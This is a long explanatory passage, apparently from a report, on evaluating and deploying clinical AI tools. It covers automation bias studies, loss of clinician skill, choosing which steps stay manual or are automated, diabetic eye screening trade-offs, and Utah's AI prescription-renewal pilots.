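The hospital can go ahead with the tool if the remaining errors are unlikely to cause harm or if staff can reliably catch them. If staff can recognise the patients at risk beforehand, the hospital can go ahead with limits, by requiring a human check for those patients or not using the tool on them. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding a group may leave it with worse care than everyone else, so the hospital has to check what care the excluded patients get instead. The hospital can also stop, which is easiest before launch, when no one depends on the tool yet.

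Liu and colleagues also recommend agreeing on hard-stop thresholds, which are minimum performance levels. If the tool falls below one in use, the hospital withdraws it immediately, without further debate.

The written record should let someone who wasn't there understand the decision. It should include the tool's version and operating point, where the test cases came from, every serious error, the number of cases in each subgroup, the updated FMEA, and the names of those who decided. The developer and the staff who will use the tool should get the findings. Liu and colleagues would also report errors to the regulator, including those that local staff caught, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

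For the repeat-prescription practice, the decision might read: "We will use the model with limits. It writes drafts for a doctor, who makes the decision. Patients whose blood results arrive as scanned letters stay with the manual process. The prescribing software blocks daily methotrexate. We found no serious error in 100 agreed requests, so up to 3% could still contain one. We have not tested how doctors respond to the drafts. Any doctor can switch the model off, and we repeat these tests before accepting a new version."

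## How clinicians come to accept wrong advice: automation bias

A silent trial measures what a tool gets wrong. Once staff can see the output, the number of errors that reach patients also depends on how often the person checking it notices a mistake. Automation bias makes that person less likely to notice. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the tool did not flag

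Automation bias takes two forms. Clinicians act on a tool's wrong advice, or they miss something because the tool did not flag it. In the repeat-prescription practice, a doctor might approve a draft with the wrong dose, or might overlook an overdue blood test because the draft contained no warning.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment on each form. To study wrong advice, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. No real product was involved, and the 30%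 error rate in the last 40 suggestions is far higher than that of screening software. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even expert radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

The other experiment tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from England's health service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

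Missed findings are harder for a hospital to detect than wrong advice, because they leave no false statement in the record for anyone to question later.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing. Suppose a doctor has 50 drafts to approve, each takes a minute to compare with the record, and 2% are wrong. On average, 50 minutes of checking will find one error. When the clinic is running late, skipping these checks is the easiest way for the doctor to save time, and on most days when they do, nothing bad will happen. Because errors are rare, staff also get little practice at recognising them.

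A heavy workload makes automation bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when their mental load is high. In a trial registration on MedPath, investigators listed other suspected causes, including fatigue, financial pressure to work fast and diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else is checking. Their trial did not test these causes separately.

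Users also defer more when an output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a language model's fluently written case for a diagnosis can take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

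The perceived authority of a machine may matter less than people assume. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors therefore seem to struggle with confident advice when they are unsure, whether it comes from a machine or a person. However, a single AI tool may give the same wrong advice to every doctor in the hospital.

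### When relying on the tool is reasonable

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly, so agreeing with a tool is not in itself a bias.

Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 80. If the doctor accepts every output, 95 patients get the right answer. If the doctor overrules ten outputs, and this corrects three errors but introduces seven, only 91 patients get the right answer. Overruling the tool helps only if the doctor is right more often than the tool when they disagree.

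Doctors' own judgement can also be unreliable in hard cases, so telling them to trust it would not be enough to keep their patients safe. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors working without AI chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%).

But a high average doesn't justify relying on the tool for every patient. The invented tool A, for example, had an overall sensitivity of 90% but missed half of the cases in one group.

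Over-reliance is hard to measure because cases that are difficult for doctors are often difficult for software too. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Some of that gap may be due to harder cases rather than the advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to separate mistakes caused by the AI from those doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced a diagnosis every time, but the doctors saw it in only 140 consultations, chosen at random. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and visible, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%).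 When it was wrong and hidden, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Without the hidden group, all 29 matches could have been blamed on the AI, when perhaps a third were due to it. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper lists the tool's maker among its authors' affiliations.

### What happened when doctors got wrong advice

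The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), gave 457 US clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model, and by 4.4 points when the model also displayed an explanation. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

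Clinicians' accuracy hardly recovered when the biased model's advice came with explanations. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, and some of these were plainly irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who studied the highlighted area could have seen that something was wrong.

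The same team studied respiratory failure again, this time with 259 clinicians and real patients' records (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). On decisions where the AI model was likely to mislead, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw its inaccurate predictions. With those predictions, unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55% of decisions where the patient didn't need the treatment, and failure to treat rose from 31% to 41% of decisions where the patient did.

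Training in AI does not make doctors immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 percentage points. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

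Sources can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors using CORA, a language model that answers questions about skin disease and displays the passages it used. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

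In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and still not support the answer. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted the answer may have judged the passages more harshly.

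The most reassuring figures come from lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists read 658 cases twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without. In 32 pairs (0.6%), the pathologist was right without AI but wrong with it. In only 12 of those (0.2% of all pairs), the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI answer.

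### Why the results differ so much

The 0.2% in the lung study is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It displayed a wrong answer in 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%), and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched that wrong answer in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 readings account for the 0.2%.

The harm from bad advice is the product of two rates:

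new errors = share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that replace a right answer

In the lung study this is 2.3% × 10%, or about 0.2%. If the AI had been wrong 30% of the time, as in the mammogram experiment, and the pathologists had behaved the same way, the figure would have been 3%.

The 10% is itself low because the pathologists often had no right answer to abandon. At most 39 of the 120 readings could have been right without AI, so wrong advice overturned at least 31% of the right answers (12 of 39). The share was similar in the skin study, where doctors abandoned 35% of their right answers (17 of 48). The two groups of doctors may therefore have been about equally easy to mislead, even though one study's headline figure is 0.2%.

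| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Did researchers choose or plant the errors? | Result when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | 30% of the later images | Yes | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 259 clinicians | Half of the cases with AI | Yes | Right treatment fell from 62% to 50% |
| Trial of 44 AI-trained doctors | Half of the cases | Yes | Scores 14 points lower across all six cases |
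| Cusacovich and colleagues | 36% | No, but they chose hard cases | Doctors matched the wrong diagnosis in 57%, against 40% when it was hidden |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 13% | No | Doctors abandoned 17 of 48 right answers |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | No | 12 right answers lost among 120 wrong outputs |

Researchers plant errors in a tool's output because real errors can be too rare to study. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a study of 100 decisions would contain about two wrong outputs, too few to learn anything from. But the overall fall in accuracy depends on how many errors the researchers planted, so a hospital can't use it to predict the fall with its own tool. A hospital can learn more from how people responded to the wrong outputs.

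Expertise gives some protection. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. In the study of 259 clinicians, accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, and by 10 points among physicians. The study was not designed to compare these groups, so the gap is only suggestive. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

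It is less clear whether real work makes automation bias better or worse. In an experiment, a wrong answer hurts nobody, so participants may take less care than they would with a patient. But they also know that someone is studying them, have few interruptions, and may become suspicious after seeing several bad suggestions in an hour, while a doctor who has seen 200 good drafts in a row has no such warning.

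There is little direct evidence from clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. Their software was barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

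### How a better tool can leave patients no safer

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of the 200 errors, so 60 reach patients. The developer then halves the error rate to 1%. Because reviewers see fewer errors, they relax and catch only 40% of the 100 errors in the next 10,000 outputs, so 60 still reach patients.

| Wrong outputs | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
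|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Halving the error rate helps only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by less than double. Here that share doubles from 30% to 60%, so just as many errors get through as before. If the reviewers relaxed further and missed 80%, patients would be worse off than before the improvement.

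If a hospital counts only the errors its staff catch, the fall from 140 to 40 looks like a 71% improvement, even though the same number of errors still reach patients. To notice the problem, the hospital has to measure how many errors staff miss, and measure again after each improvement to the tool.

These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above followed the same reviewers while a tool improved, so how much reviewers would relax, if at all, is a guess. A starting catch rate of 70% may be too high. The physicists who checked radiotherapy plans for wrong margins caught 60%. In the lung study, the final diagnosis was right in only 26 of the 120 readings with a wrong AI answer, or 22%, although the pathologists also got many of those cases wrong without the AI.

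### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch errors only if they can still do the task themselves. If a tool does most of that task for them, their ability may fade.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all 1,443 colonoscopies.

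Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez lists the season, longer-term trends and the mix of patients as possibilities. The mix could matter a good deal if doctors began using the AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, because the patients examined without it would then have fewer to find. The study also can't show whether the fall lasted beyond three months, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when no marks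 appeared.

Sánchez's review, whose searches ran until August 2026, found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI, and so none that confirmed or refuted the finding. One person chose the studies, so the review may have missed some. For now, loss of skill is a plausible risk supported by one worrying result.

Even if the loss is real, patients may still gain overall. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If doctors gain that much with AI and lose 6 points without it, patients as a group benefit once doctors use AI in more than roughly 30 to 40% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different countries and treats all adenomas alike, although the extra ones found in the trial with the larger gain were mostly small. Patients whose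 colonoscopy falls on a day when the system is down would still be worse off.

### Ignoring correct advice

A doctor who dismisses a correct warning can harm a patient as much as one who follows a wrong warning. This under-reliance gets less attention, partly because the result looks like an ordinary human error.

Failure to adopt correct advice can be common. In the skin study, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and the doctors failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them (36%). *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, although they followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. The participants in the newer study, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.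 A hospital may well employ both clinicians who rely little on AI and clinicians who often accept its incorrect advice.

In the lung-pathology results, the AI's answer was right in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who could see it were right in only 91.7%. In more than 300 readings, they gave a wrong diagnosis although the right one was on the screen. They gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12.

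Language models show a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 US doctors access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, though doctors with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone. All of these cases were written, so the doctors could not examine a patient, which is one of their main advantages over the software.

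Some under-reliance is a reasonable response to a bad tool. Staff who had to assess eight patients flagged by the Epic sepsis model to find one with sepsis had good reason to doubt the next alert. But this distrust may persist after the tool improves, or carry over to a better one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that people who already dislike AI are less likely to agree with its recommendations.

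The repeat-prescription practice can use its silent trial to see how the two problems combine. Among 1,200 requests, the pharmacist preferred the doctor's decision to the model's draft in 60 cases and the model's draft in 20, so without the model, patients get the worse decision in 20 cases. Suppose the doctor sees the drafts, rejects 70% of the 60 worse ones and accepts 70% of the 20 better ones. The doctor then accepts 18 worse drafts and rejects six better ones, which makes 24 worse decisions, four more than without the model. If the doctor rejects 80% of the worse drafts and accepts 80% of the better ones, the total falls to 16.

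The break-even point is 75%. A doctor told to be more suspicious might reject more of the bad drafts but also more of the good ones, so the practice would need to measure both rates.

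## Choosing which steps stay manual, are shared or are fully automated

A clinic can choose a different level of automation for each step of a tool's work. The repeat-prescription practice could let software collect the record by itself, have the model and a doctor share the decision to issue, and leave any conversation about stopping a medicine to the doctor. These steps need separate arrangements because they fail in different ways.

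Doctronic's renewal service in Utah already divides the work between software and clinicians, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Software confirms the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label without a clinician. If a national pharmacy database holds a newer prescription with a different dose, the request goes to a doctor. Clinicians still handle new prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled drugs, which are outside the system.

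### What pushes a step one way or the other

The worst plausible failure matters more than the typical one. Staff can move a review that the practice's software books a week late, but if the software prescribes methotrexate daily instead of weekly, the patient may die before anyone notices. The risk of grave and irreversible harm is a reason against automating a step, though a clinic can sometimes limit the harm first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes a first supply of only 30 days and a doctor's visit at about day 90 for three drugs that prevent blood clots, so that a wrong renewal can't continue for long.

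A human check is useful only if a person can detect the failure in the time available. An implanted defibrillator has to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock within seconds, so no doctor can confirm the decision first. These devices follow fixed rules and do not learn from data. Ramanathan and Trayanova note that the rules can trigger inappropriate treatment in cases the rule writers did not anticipate, such as fast atrial fibrillation. Patients accept that risk because waiting for a person would defeat the purpose of the device. A repeat prescription can usually wait a day, so a person has time to check it.

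Steps also differ in how long they take to check. If checking takes as long as doing the task, as it can when a doctor has to reread the whole record to find what a summary left out, sharing the step with the AI saves no time. The clinic then has to choose between manual work and full automation, because staff under time pressure will probably approve the output without properly checking it, which makes the step automated in practice.

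Well-defined tasks are easier to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) contrast reading medical images with recognising sepsis in children. An image task is often self-contained, so a model can do it without knowing much else about the patient. The definition of childhood sepsis depends partly on "suspected infection", which in practice means that a doctor has ordered a test for infection. A model trained on that definition could rely on doctors' suspicions, as the Epic sepsis model seems to have done. Sepsis also unfolds over time. Two children can have identical readings at noon while one is recovering and the other is getting worse, and a model that sees only those readings will give the same answer for both.

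The team also has to ask what happens to the patient without the tool. A tool that would replace a prompt examination by a specialist has to do much better than one that would replace no examination at all. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, which strengthens the case for automated renewals. But patients without automated renewals would not always go without medicine, because Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of most regular medicines, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

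Finally, a step isn't ready for automation unless a named person or organisation can answer for the result. They need access to a record of what the software did and the power to stop it. This applies however accurate the tool is and whoever would be legally liable for compensation.

These criteria can conflict, and adding them up as a score would hide the conflict. The defibrillator's failures are serious and no one can check them in time, which would normally rule out automation. Automation is still the right choice here because the patient would probably die without it.

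### Where manual work fits, and what it costs

Some decisions are too rare for a hospital to test a tool on them properly. If a hospital makes a grave decision ten times a year, it would need 30 years to collect 300 cases, and even a clean record would not rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. Staff would also see too few of the tool's outputs to learn when to doubt them.

Other decisions have no agreed right answer. A woman of 84 with cancer may prefer three good months at home to a year of hospital treatment, and her neighbour with the same scan may prefer the opposite. A model can estimate how long each might live, but its training data has no label for the correct choice for either of them. Someone has to talk to the patient, partly to help her work out what she wants.

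Manual work is also the safer default for patients unlike those in the test data. Ramanathan and Trayanova point out that it is hard to predict how deep learning models will behave when the equipment, signal noise or patient population changes. A clinician facing an unfamiliar case may be wrong too, but can examine the patient, ask questions and call a colleague. Habli and colleagues mention the "end of the bed" test, in which an experienced clinician sees at a glance that a patient looks ill. The electronic record doesn't contain that information, so a tool that outperforms doctors when both have only the record may not outperform them on the ward.

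Software can make a manual decision easier without taking part in it. Habli and colleagues discuss ambulance call handlers, who miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests. Software could improve the sound of a poor phone line or make a distressed caller's speech clearer, while the call handler still decides whether the patient is in cardiac arrest.

Keeping a step manual also has drawbacks, as that miss rate shows. Sokol and colleagues cite diagnostic error rates of 1–2% in visual specialties such as radiology and about 15% in many other areas of medicine. Doctors often fix on a first impression or stop looking too early, and experts seem to do this more than beginners. Doctors also get tired, and two doctors may treat the same patient differently.

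Delays are harder to see than a tool's mistakes. A patient who runs out of tablets while waiting two months for an appointment does not appear in any report of AI errors, and often does not appear in any incident report. A clinic that keeps a step manual should therefore estimate how many patients wait, give up or never arrive as carefully as it estimates the tool's mistakes.

### Automating only the clearest cases

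A clinic can also split a single step between software and clinicians, which Habli and colleagues call "decision referral". The software decides the cases where it is very likely to be right, with nobody rechecking them, and clinicians decide the rest as usual.

In an invented example of how this could work, a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 are normal. The software clears the 100 that look most clearly normal and sends the other 900 to a radiologist. The developer sets the operating point very strictly because a wrongly cleared X-ray could hide a tumour, while sending one to the radiologist unnecessarily takes only a little extra time.

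Automating the clearly normal X-rays saves less work than the number of images suggests, because they are quicker to read. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays are clearly normal and take one minute each, while the others take three on average, the software removes 10% of the images but only 100 of 2,800 minutes, or about 3.6% of the work. Habli and colleagues make the same point, noting that the cases software can safely take are probably the easiest.

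To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays contain an important abnormality, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 cleared X-rays and find no such abnormality. Because the software clears only one in ten, the hospital would have to test it on about 30,000 ordinary X-rays. A high certainty score is not enough, since a model can be confidently wrong. The Adelaide hip model, for example, gave a low fracture score to a displaced break that any doctor would have seen. After launch, a radiologist should still read a random sample of the cleared images, because nobody else will look at them.

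### A worked comparison: screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic eye screening is a good candidate for full automation, partly because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. Software such as IDx-DR checks one kind of photograph for one disease, and Sokol and colleagues list the detection of diabetic retinopathy among the successes of medical AI. The disease usually develops over years, so the next screening can catch some of the cases the software misses.

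In an illustrative group of 10,000 people with diabetes, 500 have eye disease that needs treatment. A real service would replace these figures with its own.

- Specialist examination reaches half of the people and finds 95% of the disease among them.
- An automated test at the ordinary diabetes visit reaches 90% and finds 87% of the disease among them. Its specificity is 90.7%, so it wrongly refers 9.3% of the people without disease.
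- A combined service keeps the specialist for the half who already attend and gives the automated test to everyone else who comes to an ordinary visit.

The comparison assumes that specialists raise no false alarms, that everyone who sees a specialist also attends ordinary visits, and that everyone with a referral goes.

| | Specialist only | Automated test only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
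| Cases found | 238 | 392 | 412 |
| Cases missed at the examination or test | 12 | 58 | 38 |
| Cases never reached | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Needless referrals | 0 | 795 | 353 |

The automated test is less accurate than the specialist but finds 154 more cases because it reaches far more people. It also leads to about five unnecessary referrals for each extra case. Specialists would still have less work, with 1,187 referrals instead of 5,000 examinations.

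A full switch to the automated test would be worse for people who already see a specialist, because the specialist finds 238 of the 250 cases among them and the test would find about 218. The combined service avoids that loss and finds the most disease, but it also uses the most specialist time, about 5,500 appointments. A region with few specialists might not be able to offer it.

Several changes would reverse the choice between the specialist and the automated test:

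- **Better attendance at the specialist.** If specialists reached more than about 82% of people, they would find more cases than the automated test. Free transport or evening clinics might achieve this in a city, though probably not in a remote area.
- **Patients who don't follow up.** A flag treats nobody. If fewer than about 61% of the people with a correct flag go on to see a specialist, the automated test leads to fewer treated cases. Only half of this population saw a specialist in the first place. If the same share followed up, 196 of the 392 would get treatment, fewer than with specialists alone.
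- **A rarer disease.** If only 100 of the 10,000 had eye disease, the automated test would still find more cases (78 against about 48). But it would make 829 needless referrals, or about 27 for each extra case found.
- **More dangerous misses.** The comparison counts every case equally. If the 58 misses included most of the people about to lose their sight, finding more mild disease would not make up for them.

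The follow-up rate is the easiest of these to overlook because it doesn't depend on the software. A hospital could gain more by booking the specialist appointment before the patient leaves than by buying a more accurate test.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The first results from Utah's pilot, which is often described as automated prescribing, come from a shared process. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still checking every renewal before it went to the pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The results therefore can't show what happens without that check.

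They do show how often the AI system and the doctors disagreed in the first five months. The published percentages, applied to 1,000 requests, give roughly these numbers:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| – neither doctor approved | 22 |
| System did not renew and passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
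| – doctor agreed with the system's caution | 193 |
| – doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic reports 97% agreement, counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals. Without a check, all 720 renewals would go out, including the 22 that neither doctor approved. Most of those 22 might have been harmless. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

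The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so a missing test result could lead both the doctor and the system to the wrong decision. A high agreement rate is therefore much better evidence that the system's reasoning is sound than that its information is complete. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found many refusals too cautious. That would help some of the 87 patients, but it would also change the operating point, so the 91% figure would no longer describe the system in use.

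#### How the checks are meant to fall away

Under the agreement, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out and for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. They then review a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, counts the first review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. The review is a meaningful safeguard, but even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%.

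Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase differently, with doctors checking only 10% of cases. This difference matters for rare failures. If 5 of 1,000 renewals contain a serious error, a full review gives doctors a chance to catch all five, while a random 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one.

Doctronic's proposal lists the approval rate and the agreement rate among its benchmarks but gives no figure that the system must reach before the next phase. A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's software writes first-time prescriptions for acne, has stricter terms. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes its three stages. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the software prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly. After that,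 doctors review a 10% monthly sample and every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Meeting those pass marks would not prove the software is safe, because the true rate of serious events could still be up to 3% even if a hundred patients had none. Acne is a sensible place to start, because delay and error usually do less harm there than in heart disease.

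#### The argument over the pilot

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state replies in its memorandum that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics assume. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose records they can't see. The comparison is fair, but the state concedes that it has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine one. Past test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is the kind the pilot covers.

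The office decided against requiring access to each patient's health record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share the record or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. It argued partly that the list of medicines leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the agreement's list includes metformin for diabetes, and the memorandum lists a kidney test as relevant to that drug. It also argued that doctors check every renewal in the first phase, but those checks will end if the pilot goes to plan, so they can't justify automation without them.

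The same memorandum is more convincing where it considers the medicines separately. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the approved list, and sending patients on certain blood thinners to a doctor if they report any sign of bleeding. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salt levels, it recommends a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Automating only medicines like vitamin D and hay fever tablets would be much easier to defend than automating the whole list, which includes drugs that can cause a fatal bleed.

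Faster renewals could help patients, but the benefit has not been measured. The memorandum cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled, but that share includes people who can't afford the medicine, and faster renewals would not help them. In its three-month update, the state said there was not yet robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

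Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new projects in October, including one in physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic among four companies with pilots. Outside evaluation should make the next results easier to trust than figures from a company's own doctors.

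### Must a person always check?

Many doctors and health authorities believe that a person should approve every decision about a patient. The American Medical Association said of Utah's pilot that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". Habli and colleagues report that guidance in England's health service requires a human to make the final decision wherever AI is used. The reasoning is that a clinician may know something the software doesn't, can notice an absurd result and can be held to account.

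Habli and colleagues doubt that simply adding a clinician at the end works. The clinician must either repeat most of the work, which removes the benefit of the tool, or trust the tool and approve its output. Approving output on trust gives patients little protection and leaves the clinician to take the blame for errors.

A weak check can also do harm. Suppose the eye-screening service requires a doctor to confirm every automated result, and the doctor catches half of the 58 misses. Cases found rise from 392 to 421. But the result now arrives by letter a week later instead of during the visit, and some patients don't respond. If more than about 7% of the people with disease don't respond, fewer of them get treatment than before. The doctor might also cancel some needless referrals, which would be a benefit, so the service would have to measure both effects.

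The false comfort that a doctor's review can create is harder to measure. Managers who believe that the doctor catches the errors may accept a less accurate tool or stop testing it. The doctor may approve its output quickly, believing that the developer has tested the tool thoroughly.

A human check is well justified when the reviewer has information the tool lacks, has time to use it and can prevent serious harm. A pharmacist who knows that a patient has just left hospital meets all three conditions. A human check is also well justified when a tool is new, because the clinic learns which failures occur by checking every case.

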